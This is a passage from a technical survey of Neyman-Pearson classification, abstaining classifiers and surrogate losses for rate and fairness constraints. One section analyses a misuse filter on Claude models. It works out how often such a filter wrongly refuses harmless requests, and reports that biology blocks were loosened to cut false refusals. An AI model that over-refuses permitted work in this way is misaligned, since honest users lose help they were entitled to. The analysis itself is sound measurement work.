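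Scott and Nowak also compare this approach with cost-sensitive learning, which assigns a cost to each kind of error and minimises the total. The user sets one number in each approach, either the level $\alpha$ or the ratio of costs. For every $\alpha$ some cost ratio leads to the same rule, but finding it requires knowing the distributions. The choice of approach therefore depends on which number the user can set more realistically. It's hard to say how many times worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm, but the operator of a network intrusion detector knows how many alerts the staff can inspect and can set $\alpha$ accordingly.

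Cost-sensitive learning also requires knowing how common each class is, which training data can misrepresent. Engineers building a fault detector may have to break machines on purpose to get examples of faults, and cancer is far more common among patients at a cancer research hospital than in the general population. The type I and type II error rates are each measured within one class, so neither depends on the class proportions.

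### Why matching the sample error isn't enough

An obvious way to apply the limit is to train a score and pick the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the negatives in the sample. Tong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets from the two normal distributions above, each with about 500 negatives. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true type I error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

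A sample error is about as likely to be too low as too high. If 25 of 500 negatives score above the threshold, the sample error is exactly 5%, but the true error may be 4% or 6%, and the chance that it exceeds 5% is about 55%. With 500 negatives, the true error is usually within about one percentage point of the 5% limit, but with 60 it often lies anywhere between 2% and 8%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, also point out that any method that respects the limit only on average can have around a 50% chance of exceeding it. They classify molecules, and the error they limit is calling a toxic compound safe. Neural networks with no special calibration exceeded the limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high.

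### Choosing the threshold by rank

Tong and colleagues leave a margin below the limit and calculate exactly how large it must be. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The user chooses the limit $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the true type I error ends up above $\alpha$. The method then has four steps:

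1. Split the negative examples at random into two halves. Train the score on one half together with all the positives.
2. Score the $n$ negatives in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest, $T_{(1)}\le\dots\le T_{(n)}$.
3. For each rank $k$, calculate the probability $v(k)$ that a threshold at $T_{(k)}$ breaks the limit.
4. Take the smallest $k$ with $v(k)\le\delta$ and predict positive for every new case that scores above $T_{(k)}$.

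The probability in the third step comes from a coin-tossing argument. Let $q$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all negatives exceed. A threshold at $T_{(k)}$ breaks the limit only if it lies below $q$, which means that at most $n-k$ of the held-out scores are above $q$. Each held-out score is above $q$ with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The number above $q$, written $A$, therefore follows a binomial distribution, and

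$$v(k)=P(A\le n-k),\qquad P(A=i)=\frac{n!}{i!\,(n-i)!}\,\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

This argument does not depend on the shape of the distributions or the quality of the score. Ties between scores can only lower the true probability of a violation. However, the held-out negatives must play no part in training and must come from the same distribution as future negatives (a later section covers distributions that shift). When Tong and colleagues applied the method to their 1,000 simulated data sets with $\alpha=\delta=5\%$, at least 95% of the classifiers met the limit.

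A single random split wastes some data, so the algorithm can also repeat the split several times and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. The proof covers only the single-split version. In simulations, voting kept the type I error under control and lowered the type II error.

The strictest available threshold is the highest held-out score, $T_{(n)}$. It breaks the limit if all $n$ scores happen to fall below $q$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. If that is more than $\delta$, no lower rank can succeed either, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also notes. The method therefore needs

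$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

For $\alpha=\delta=5\%$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so the minimum is 59 held-out negatives, or about 118 negatives in total before the split. The minimum is 29 for $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, and 45 for $\alpha=5\%$ and $\delta=10\%$ (Tong and colleagues swap these two figures). With $\delta=5\%$, it rises to 299 for $\alpha=1\%$ and 2,995 for $\alpha=0.1\%$.

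A sample of the minimum size meets the limit but greatly reduces power. The table shows this loss for the same two normal distributions, with $\alpha=\delta=5\%$. The last two columns are medians over possible samples.

| Held-out negatives | Number allowed above the threshold | True type I error | Positives caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.3% | 57% |
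| 5,000 | 224 | 4.5% | 62% |
| Distributions known | – | 5% | 64% |

With 59 held-out negatives, the classifier's false positive rate is typically less than a quarter of the limit $\alpha$, and it catches 39% of the positives instead of 64%. Most of this loss disappears with a few hundred held-out negatives. More positives or a better learning method would catch more positives at every sample size, but the margin below $\alpha$ depends only on the number of held-out negatives.

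The shortage is most serious when the class to protect is the rare one. Tong and colleagues analysed 6,365 records from a project that forecasts mass killings by states, only 60 of which preceded the start of one. They gave those 60 the negative label because missing one is the worse error. They used half of the 60 to train the score, which left 30 for setting the threshold. With $\delta=10\%$, 30 cases are too few to guarantee any limit below 7.4%. They suggest a limit of 20% on missed mass killings if political scientists want false alarms on no more than 40% of the other records. The guarantee may be weaker than it looks here, because the records follow countries over 50 years and successive years in one country are unlikely to be independent.

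They read the 20% off a graph called an NP-ROC band. For each threshold, the band plots an upper limit on the type I error that holds with probability $1-\delta$, against a range for the power, whereas an ordinary ROC curve plots the errors measured on a sample. Users can see how much power they would lose under a strict limit before choosing one.

### What a convex surrogate guarantees

The umbrella method controls the type I error but doesn't guarantee that the type II error is close to the best possible. Tong and colleagues explain that no such guarantee is available without assumptions about the data. Rigollet and Tong had earlier looked for a guarantee on both errors, with the limit applied during training. They also wanted the true type I error to be at most $\alpha$, whereas earlier theory allowed $\alpha$ plus a tolerance.

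Rigollet and Tong prove that a natural approach can fail if the limit applies to error counts. The approach is to tighten the limit on the sample, for example to 4.5% when the true limit is 5%, and to tighten it less as the sample grows. In their counterexample, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both classes. One base classifier gives every case a score of −1. The other gives a score of +1 if $x\le\alpha$ and −1 otherwise. A weighted average of the two scores is positive either for all cases with $x\le\alpha$ or for none, so the type I error is either $\alpha$ or zero.

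A limit even slightly below $\alpha$ forces the classifier to flag no cases. Its type II error is then 100% instead of $100\%-\alpha$, and more data does not close the gap. This example rules out a general guarantee, although it is artificial, since no classifier could tell these two classes apart, and the gap is only five percentage points if $\alpha$ is 5%. Randomization would solve the problem, because flagging cases with $x\le\alpha$ with probability 0.9 gives a type I error of $0.9\alpha$ and loses only $0.1\alpha$ in power. Rigollet and Tong consider only weighted averages of scores, which do not include such randomized classifiers.

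Their solution is to replace the count with a convex surrogate $\varphi$, a function that never decreases and equals 1 at a score of zero. The surrogate is then at least as large as the indicator at every score, so its average over the negatives is at least as large as the type I error. Training combines $M$ base classifiers, with outputs between −1 and 1, into a weighted vote $h$. It minimises the surrogate type II error subject to

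$$\frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{i=1}^{n^-}\varphi\big(h(x_i)\big)\ \le\ \alpha-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n^-}},\qquad \kappa=4\sqrt2\,\Lambda\sqrt{\log(2M/\delta)},$$

where the sum runs over the $n^-$ negative examples and $\Lambda$ is the steepest slope of $\varphi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every vote that meets this condition has a true type I error of at most $\alpha$. Tightening the limit is now harmless in large samples, because a convex function changes gradually. If some vote has a surrogate type I error of $\alpha-\nu_0$, tightening the limit by $\nu$ raises the best surrogate type II error by at most $\varphi(1)\,\nu/(\nu_0-\nu)$, which goes to zero with $\nu$.

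In practice the guarantee requires a lot of data. With ten base classifiers, a slope of at most 1 and $\alpha=\delta=5\%$, $\kappa$ is about 13.8. The condition then can't be met with fewer than about 77,000 negative examples, because its right-hand side is negative below that number. The rank method needs 59. The difference is partly because the bound of Rigollet and Tong covers every possible weighting of the base classifiers at once, while the rank method applies to a score that is already fixed.

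The surrogate also uses up some of the limit. Under the hinge loss, $\max(0,1+z)$, a negative case with a score of −0.5 is classified correctly but still adds 0.5 to the sum. A classifier that gives every negative this score makes no type I errors, yet its surrogate type I error is 50%. The guarantee on the type II error compares the result with the best vote that meets the surrogate limit, and Rigollet and Tong leave open how far that vote is from the best one under the true limit.

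### Limiting both errors by abstaining

If the classes overlap, limiting one error may leave the other unacceptably high. In the example with two normal distributions, a type I error of 5% means missing 36% of the positives even when the distributions are known. Researchers have recently studied classifiers that can limit both errors by abstaining on difficult cases and passing them to a person.

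Suppose the classifier in that example predicts negative below 0.355, predicts positive above 1.645 and abstains in between. It misclassifies 5% of each class and abstains on 31% of cases. Because it decides only 69% of each class, its error rate among the cases it decides is 7%. Lowering that rate to 5% requires a wider gap between the thresholds, which raises the abstention rate to 43%. Papers in this area use both definitions of the error rate, so their abstention rates are not directly comparable.

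In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) count errors as a share of the whole class. Their method learns one region for each class and abstains where the two overlap. With $n$ examples, its abstention rate exceeds that of the best pair of regions by order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ measures how flexible the family of regions is. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case.

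This result allows each error to exceed its limit by a small tolerance. Requiring errors strictly below the limits can ruin the result, much as Rigollet and Tong found, and in one constructed example it forces the classifier to abstain on every case. To keep the average error within the limit, Kalan and colleagues choose at random between two regions. If the limit is 5% and the tolerance is one percentage point, they use the learned region with probability 5/6 and otherwise a region that contains every case. The learned region has an error of at most 6% and the other region has none, so the average is at most 5%.

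For neural networks, surrogates replace the counts. On 19,020 simulated telescope events, with both error limits set at 5%, the better version of this method abstained on 43% of test cases, compared with 60% for an older method that thresholds estimated class probabilities. Its two error rates averaged 4.2% and 4.9% over ten runs. Both varied by about 0.9 points from run to run, so some runs probably exceeded 5%.

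Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, look at errors among the decided cases. They show that the best rule again depends on the likelihood ratio, now with two cut-offs. They also find that, for two normal distributions and a very low target error, a classifier can meet the target by abstaining on a negligible share of cases if the classes have more than half the separation it would need to decide every case.

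For real data, their method sets the thresholds so that the sample errors meet the limits. The true errors can still exceed the limits, as they can with the obvious threshold for a single limit. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) tested the method on simulated data with both limits at 10%. At least one true error exceeded its limit in 50% to 77% of runs with normal distributions, and in 36% to 73% of runs where the classes formed concentric rings.

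Rava, who worked on both papers, and Gang propose a replacement with a guarantee for finite samples. It checks every possible pair of thresholds on held-out data from both classes. A pair that makes $e$ errors and $c$ correct decisions in a class gets the value

$$B_\alpha(e,c)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\Big(\frac r\alpha\Big)^{e}\Big(\frac{1-r}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{c}dr,$$

which measures how much better the counts fit an error rate below $\alpha$ than a rate of exactly $\alpha$. The pair passes if this value is high enough in both classes. With $\delta=5\%$ and limits of 5%, for example, 105 decisions without an error are enough in each class.

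Checking thousands of pairs would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Rava and Gang show that, within each class, a single sequence of simulated coin tosses bounds the values of all the bad pairs at once, so they can calculate the pass mark once, however many pairs they check. The final rule decides every case that any passing pair would decide. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both of its true errors are within their limits.

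The guarantee requires that the score and limits be fixed before the check, and that the held-out cases be drawn independently, within each class, from the same distribution as future cases. The score doesn't have to be accurate, and the proportions of the two classes may change. In the simulations, at least one error exceeded its limit in at most 0.54% of runs, far below the permitted 5%. Because the method is this conservative, it abstains more often than a rule based on the true distributions would. For normal distributions two standard deviations apart, it abstained on 42% of cases, compared with 19% for that rule. At three standard deviations, the figures were 1.7% and zero.

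Real data can be much harder. Rava and Gang predicted reoffending within two years for 6,172 people in Florida, using age, the number of earlier offences and the score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. With both error rates limited to 30%, the classifier abstained on 36% of people. At 25% it abstained on 64%, and at 20% on 96%. The 20% limit therefore leaves nearly every decision to a person, and it doesn't cover that person's errors.

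### A fixed false positive rate when positives are rare

The AI company Anthropic runs a misuse filter on conversations with its Claude models and has published figures for both kinds of error. The filter should refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for weapons, without refusing harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version refused over 95% of test attempts at misuse. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), that version also refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use, while the new version refuses 0.05%.

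These two percentages are shares of all traffic, so they are positive rates, not false positive rates. Anthropic can measure them without labelling any conversations. Because some refusals are correct, the false positive rate is slightly lower than the published figure if misuse is rare.

Even a very low false positive rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. If a share $\pi$ of exchanges is misuse, the share of refusals that are correct is

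$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

The table applies this to a million exchanges, on the assumption that the filter catches 95% of misuse and that the two published rates are false positive rates. The amounts of misuse are invented.

| Misuse per million exchanges | Misuse caught | Harmless exchanges refused at 0.05% | Refusals that are correct at 0.05% | Refusals that are correct at 0.38% |
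|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% | 20% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The number of harmless exchanges refused is practically the same in every row, because the limit applies only to the harmless class. When misuse becomes ten times rarer, correct refusals also become ten times rarer. The false positive rate must be no higher than roughly $\pi$ times the recall, about 0.01% in the middle row, for at least half of the refusals to be correct. Neyman-Pearson classification limits the harm to honest users, but a company that wants most of its refusals to be correct needs a limit on precision instead.

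The new filter has two stages. The first classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. For example, if the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second confirms 1% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.05%. If 100 exchanges in a million are misuse and the first stage flags nearly all of them, misuse makes up about 0.2% of the exchanges that reach the second stage, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. However, the second stage never receives the exchanges that the first misses, so adding a stage can only lower the recall of the whole system.

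Proving that a filter meets such a low limit also takes a lot of data. With $\delta=5\%$, the rank method needs at least 5,990 held-out harmless exchanges for a limit of 0.05%. With exactly 5,990, the threshold must be their highest score. Someone also has to confirm that these exchanges are harmless.

An average false positive rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among some users. Biologists' harmless questions, for instance, are more likely than most to resemble dangerous ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. The model still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A separate limit for harmless biology questions would protect these users directly. With a 1% limit, the rank method would need at least 299 such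 questions to set the threshold.

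## Replacing counts with smooth losses, and the error this brings

Training a model under a rate constraint, unlike moving a threshold, requires a gradient, so engineers limit the average of a surrogate loss instead of the count. Depending on the surrogate, the new condition can be much stricter than the original limit, too loose to have any effect, or impossible to meet.

### The common surrogates

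Let $z$ be the score of a case. The hinge is zero for $z$ below −1 and rises in a straight line above that. The ramp rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from −½ to ½, and is flat on either side. The sigmoid has a similar shape without the corners. The linear surrogate is $z$ itself. The log-sigmoid is smooth and similar in shape to the hinge.

The last column of the table gives each function's average over ten cases with scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.8, −1.5 and −3.0.

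| Function | Formula | Convex? | Upper bound on the indicator? | Average over the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | $I[z\ge0]$ | No | – | 50% |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1+z)$ | Yes | Yes | 108% |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log(1+e^{z})$ | Yes | Only if divided by $\log 2$ | 80% |
| Ramp | $\max(0,\min(1,\tfrac12+z))$ | No | Only if doubled | 48% |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | No | Only if doubled | 48% |
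| Linear | $z$ | Yes | No | −17% |

If a surrogate is an upper bound on the indicator, as Rigollet and Tong's convex surrogate is, capping its average also caps the positive rate. The ramp and the sigmoid are not upper bounds, because they equal ½ at the threshold, where the indicator is 1. Doubling either one gives an upper bound, so a sigmoid average of at most 25% guarantees a positive rate of at most 50%.

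Convexity makes the problem easier to solve. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. When a linear classifier is trained with a convex loss and a cap on the average of a convex surrogate, standard solvers can find the global optimum, but this does not carry over to neural networks.

The ramp and the sigmoid come close to the true 50% in this example because their errors cancel. They count cases just above the threshold as less than 1 and cases just below it as more than 0. If all ten scores were 0.1, the errors would not cancel, and the sigmoid average would be 52.5% even though every prediction would be positive.

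### A cap enforced through the hinge

Suppose positive predictions are capped at 50% of the ten cases. The model already meets the cap, since five scores are above zero. But the hinge average is 108%, so training under the surrogate constraint has to change the scores. The two highest scores contribute 5.2 of the hinge total of 10.8, because the hinge keeps rising as a score moves further above the threshold.

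The simplest change is to lower every score by the same amount. Lowering them by 0.84 brings the hinge average to exactly 50%. Only the first two cases stay above the threshold, with scores of 1.16 and 0.36, so the positive rate is 20%. Enforcing the limit through the surrogate therefore removes three of the five positive predictions, even though the model already met the limit.

A model can also change some scores more than others, but this helps only to a limited extent because each positive prediction adds at least 1 to the hinge total. To keep five positive predictions within the 50% cap, the model would have to place those five cases exactly at the threshold and the other five at −1 or below.

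A minimum rate has the opposite effect. Requiring at least 50% positive predictions means allowing at most 50% negative ones. The hinge for a negative prediction is $\max(0,1-z)$, and its average over the ten original scores is 129%. Bringing that average down to 50% requires raising every score by 1.18, which makes eight of the ten cases positive.

### Why convex bounds cannot keep two groups together

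No model can meet both of these surrogate limits. For any score, the two hinges add up to at least 2, so their averages add up to at least 200%, but the two limits allow only 100% in total. The same problem arises for any requirement that two groups have similar positive rates, and with every convex upper bound.

Let $\varphi$ be a convex upper bound on the indicator. Since the indicator is 1 at the threshold, $\varphi(0)\ge1$. Convexity means that $\varphi(0)$ is at most the average of $\varphi(z)$ and $\varphi(-z)$, so

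$$\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)\ \ge\ 2\varphi(0)\ \ge\ 2\quad\text{for every }z .$$

The gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is $p^+(D_A)-p^+(D_B)$, which equals $p^+(D_A)+p^-(D_B)-1$. Replacing both rates with their upper bounds gives a relaxed gap in each direction:

$$G_{AB}=\operatorname*{avg}_{A}\varphi(z)+\operatorname*{avg}_{B}\varphi(-z)-1,\qquad G_{BA}=\operatorname*{avg}_{B}\varphi(z)+\operatorname*{avg}_{A}\varphi(-z)-1 .$$

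Adding the two and grouping the terms by group gives

$$G_{AB}+G_{BA}=\operatorname*{avg}_{A}\big[\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)\big]+\operatorname*{avg}_{B}\big[\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)\big]-2\ \ge\ 2+2-2=2 .$$

At least one of the relaxed gaps is therefore 1 or more. A true gap cannot exceed 1, so any slack small enough to restrict the true gap makes the relaxed problem infeasible. This holds for every data set and every model, including one that gives everyone the same score and so has no true gap.

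The 80% rule fails in the same way if it applies in both directions. Requiring each group's rate to be at least $r$ times the other's gives two relaxed conditions. Their left-hand sides add up to at least $4r$ and their upper limits add up to 2, so no model can meet both when $r$ is above one half.

Constraining the difference of two surrogate averages, $\operatorname{avg}_A\varphi(z)-\operatorname{avg}_B\varphi(z)$, would be feasible, but subtracting a convex function generally makes the constraint non-convex. The difference is also no longer an upper bound on the gap, because it subtracts an overestimate of $B$'s rate. Limiting the gap in only one direction is also feasible, though it may widen the gap in the other direction.

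In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found an instance of this problem in a method by Wu and colleagues, which applies the hinge in both directions. The method includes a formula for choosing the relaxed limits so that the true gap stays within a given tolerance. On a small artificial data set, no linear classifier could meet the constraints when the tolerances in the two directions were equal and at most 1.13, so the guarantee was formally correct but applied to none of them. Yet every classifier satisfies a tolerance of 1, because no gap can exceed 1.

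The ramp and the sigmoid avoid the contradiction because their values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1. The relaxed gap in one direction is then the negative of the gap in the other, as with true rates, so two groups with the same average satisfy both limits.

However, the problem is no longer convex, so training may reach only a local optimum, even for a linear classifier. Cases far from the threshold also have little influence on training. The sigmoid's slope at a score of 5 is less than 3% of its slope at zero, and the ramp's slope is zero outside the range from −½ to ½. In the ten-score example, only four cases would affect the gradient of a ramp constraint. Meeting the surrogate limit also no longer guarantees that the counted rate meets the original one.

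### Repeated convex bounding of the ramp

In their 2016 paper on dataset constraints, Goh and colleagues solved the last of these problems by having the classifier treat the ramp's value as the probability of a positive prediction. A case with a score of 0.1, for example, gets a positive prediction 60% of the time. The expected positive rate then equals the ramp average exactly, so limiting the average also limits the expected rate. In the ten-score example, the classifier always predicts positive for three cases and negative for three, and it decides the other four at random according to their ramp values. The guarantee no longer applies if an engineer deploys the model with an ordinary threshold instead.

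To handle the non-convexity, they solve a series of convex problems, each of which bounds the ramp from above. The hinge $\max(0,\tfrac12+z)$ coincides with the ramp for scores up to ½ and lies above it from there on. The constant 1 coincides with the ramp from ½ upwards. Neither function has to bound the indicator, only the ramp. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a model that meets all the limits on the ramp averages.
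2. For each case, choose the hinge if its current score is at most ½ and the constant 1 otherwise. Do the same with reversed signs for negative predictions.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem to get a new model.
4. Return to step 2 with the new scores.

The bounds equal the ramp at the current model, so the current model is feasible for the new convex problem. Any other feasible solution also meets the ramp limits, because the bounds are never below the ramp. Solving the new problem cannot make the objective worse, since the current model is one of the feasible solutions.

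In the ten-score example, the bound gives an average of 48%, the same as the ramp. Using the hinge for every case would have given 71%, because the three highest scores would have counted as 2.5, 1.7 and 1.1 instead of 1 each. However, the constant removes any incentive to lower those three scores. For the rest of that round, the constraint counts those three cases as positive even if the new model gives them negative scores.

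The algorithm must start from a model that satisfies all the constraints. A model that rejects everyone satisfies a cap on the positive rate, but when several constraints conflict, a starting point can be hard to find. The starting point also affects the final result, which Goh and colleagues expect to be suboptimal.

Two-sided limits are feasible in this scheme, but they slow it down. For each case, the bounds for a positive and a negative prediction add up to 1 if its score stays on the same piece of the ramp, and to more than 1 if it moves to another. Adding the two constraints as before, with a slack of $\varepsilon$ in each direction, shows that the two groups' average excesses over 1 can sum to at most $2\varepsilon$. If the slack is small, few scores can move to another piece in one round, so changing many decisions may take many rounds.

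For each convex problem, Goh and colleagues give every constraint a multiplier and search for the best multipliers in an outer loop. With the multipliers fixed, the remaining problem is an ordinary SVM with a weight on each example, which existing software can solve.

### Covariance constraints

A simpler approach keeps the problem convex by using the linear surrogate. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, introduced it for logistic regression and SVMs and reported fine control over fairness, often at a small cost in accuracy. The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and score. With $a_i=1$ for members of group $A$, $a_i=0$ for members of group $B$ and $\bar a$ for the share of $A$, it is

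$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(a_i-\bar a)\,z_i\right|\le c .$$

The quantity inside the bars equals $N_AN_B/N^2$ times the difference between the groups' mean scores, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the group sizes. A covariance constraint therefore limits the gap in mean scores. It is feasible in both directions because a linear function satisfies $\varphi(z)+\varphi(-z)=0$, but it does not give an upper bound on any rate computed from the classifier's decisions.

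Two groups can have equal mean scores and very different positive rates. Suppose the five members of group $A$ score 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and the five members of group $B$ score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. Both means are zero, so the covariance is also zero.

| Added to every score | Covariance | Positive rate in A | Positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
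| 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

Adding a constant to every score shifts both means equally, so it changes the decisions but not the covariance. Lohaus and colleagues show that this is true of linear relaxations in general. They illustrate it by shifting the boundary of a linear classifier trained under the covariance constraint, which changes the true gap but not the relaxed one.

They also found that the constraint has almost no effect on flexible models. They trained a kernel classifier on 1,000 records from Adult, a census data set used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With weak regularisation, which allows a complex decision boundary, tightening the covariance limit did not change the true gap. Tightening it reduced the gap only when they regularised the model strongly. A flexible model can meet the limit by changing the scores of a few people without changing their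 predictions. If group $A$ has 100 members, for example, moving one rejected person from a score of −3 to −30 lowers the group's mean by 0.27.

Lohaus and colleagues discuss an earlier guarantee for linear relaxations, which holds if the scores in each group are close on average to the decisions they produce. That condition is non-convex and hard to impose during training. Engineers can check it only on the finished model, when they can just as easily compute the true gap by counting decisions.

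Their own method uses the relaxed gap in training and the true gap to evaluate the result. It adds the signed relaxed gap to the loss with a weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ gradually moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They prove that the true gap changes continuously with $\lambda$ if the regularisation makes the problem strongly convex and some technical conditions hold. A binary search can therefore find a weight at which the gap is close to zero, if the models at the two ends of the search range favour different groups. This guarantee is subject to sampling error.

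Researchers still use covariance penalties. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply one to classifiers that learn from a stream of data. They state that equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates and that lowering the penalty may not lower the true gap, which they measure separately.

### Cases far from the threshold

Extreme scores like the 4 in group $A$ are common enough in real data to matter. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the difference between the true gap and the surrogate gap. This difference depends on how far the surrogate is from the indicator at each score. They trained logistic classifiers on three data sets and found that cases unusually far from the decision boundary made up 7.61% of the Adult data, 5.12% of the COMPAS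 data on reoffending and 0.82% of a bank marketing data set. Almost all of these cases had positive predictions.

The linear surrogate, the hinge and the log-sigmoid all keep rising with the score, so a few cases with extreme scores can dominate a group's average. The average then depends heavily on which extreme cases are in the sample, which makes the result less stable.

Yao and colleagues propose the scaled sigmoid $\sigma(wz)$ as one remedy, where $\sigma$ is the ordinary sigmoid and $w$ is positive. It never exceeds 1, and it approaches the indicator as $w$ grows. With $w=50$, its average over the ten scores is 49.9%. But the gradient then comes almost entirely from the cases closest to the threshold. The slope is about 0.33 at a score of 0.1, 0.002 at −0.2, and practically zero farther from the threshold. Yao and colleagues warn that too large a $w$ makes training harder for this reason.

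Their second remedy corrects the surrogate during training. After each round, they multiply one group's surrogate by a factor that makes the relaxed gap equal the true gap for the current model, then train again. This reduced the true gap for the unbounded surrogates but sometimes increased it for the sigmoid, which had little error to correct.

### A bound for smooth surrogates

A surrogate that stays between 0 and 1 does give a guarantee if few cases are near the threshold. Suppose that its value is at most $\gamma$ for every negative prediction and at least $1-\gamma$ for every positive one, and that the surrogate gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Group $A$'s surrogate average is then at least $(1-\gamma)\,p^+(D_A)$, and group $B$'s is at most $\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,p^+(D_B)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

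$$p^+(D_A)-p^+(D_B)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state the slightly smaller bound $\varepsilon+\gamma$, which is incorrect. If everyone in $A$ has a surrogate value of 0.9 and everyone in $B$ has 0.1, then $\gamma=0.1$ and the surrogate gap is 0.8. Their bound is therefore 0.9, but the true gap is 1. Their proof errs by rescaling the surrogate to run from −1 to 1 without doubling $\gamma$. They adapted the theorem from Yao and colleagues, whose bound of $\varepsilon/2+\gamma$ is correct for a surrogate that runs from −1 to 1 but not for the sigmoid.

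The middle columns of the table show how far every score must be from the threshold, under the corrected bound, to keep the surrogate gap to at most five percentage points.

| $\gamma$ | Distance for the ordinary sigmoid | Distance for the sigmoid with $w=50$ | Largest possible true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.022 | 40 points |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.044 | 16.7 points |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.092 | 6.1 points |

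Real data will usually contain some cases closer than this. For a surrogate that equals ½ at the threshold, like the sigmoid, each such case can add at most 1/(2n) to the gap, where n is the size of its group. Yao and colleagues derive a similar term and conclude that balanced groups help. Their bank data contains 39,210 people in one age group and 1,978 in the other. If 200 people in the smaller group were close to the threshold, they could add about five percentage points to the true gap, while 200 in the larger group could add only about a quarter of a point.

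Khatti and colleagues tested how closely the true limit follows the surrogate limit. They required each group's positive rate to be at least $\delta$ times the other's, and varied $\delta$. They imposed this as a hard constraint, whereas Yao and colleagues had added a penalty to the loss. They used the sigmoid and a "smoothed-step" function, which is the ramp with rounded corners. They trained a neural network on the Adult data and a linear model on records of law students.

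Without scaling, the smoothed step nearly achieved the required ratio on the training data, while the sigmoid fell far short. With both functions scaled by 50, the achieved ratios closely matched the required ones.

The unscaled sigmoid probably did poorly because the models' outputs were probabilities between 0 and 1. If the threshold was one half, as is usual, the distance from it was never more than ½, and the sigmoid's values all lay between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio between any two groups' surrogate averages is then at least 0.6, so every model satisfies a constraint with $\delta=0.6$. In the Adult data, the share of people with high incomes in one group is only 0.36 times that in the other, so an accurate model could satisfy this surrogate constraint and still be far below the required ratio.

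The scaling did not make training harder with their algorithm, which computes each update by solving a small constrained problem. Accuracy was slightly lower in some settings but mostly remained high. But training with the smoothed step was slower. A run on Adult took an average of 380 minutes on a laptop, compared with 149 minutes for a covariance constraint.

### Which pairs of losses lead to the right classifier

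A surrogate can also be useful without being close to the indicator at every score. In ordinary classification, minimising the logistic loss gives the classifier with the fewest errors, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, even though the loss is very different from an error count. Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out when it also holds for an objective that combines an accuracy loss with a separate fairness loss.

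They start from the count-based objective, which is the error cost plus a fixed weight $\lambda$ times the signed gap between the groups, up to constants. As before, $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a case is positive and $g(x)$ the probability that it belongs to group $A$, while $q$ is the share of $A$ in the population. For demographic parity, with equal costs for both kinds of error, the best classifier that does not see group membership predicts positive when

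$$\eta(x)-\tfrac12-\lambda\,\big(g(x)-q\big)>0 .$$

This is the shifted threshold of Xian and Zhao, written with a single weight.

Training replaces this objective with an accuracy loss minus $\lambda$ times a fairness loss. Let $\ell_+'$ and $\ell_-'$ be the slopes of the accuracy loss at a score of zero for cases with positive and negative labels, and let $m_A'$ and $m_B'$ be the slopes of the fairness loss there for members of the two groups. If the combined loss is strictly convex in the score, training leads to the right classifier exactly when

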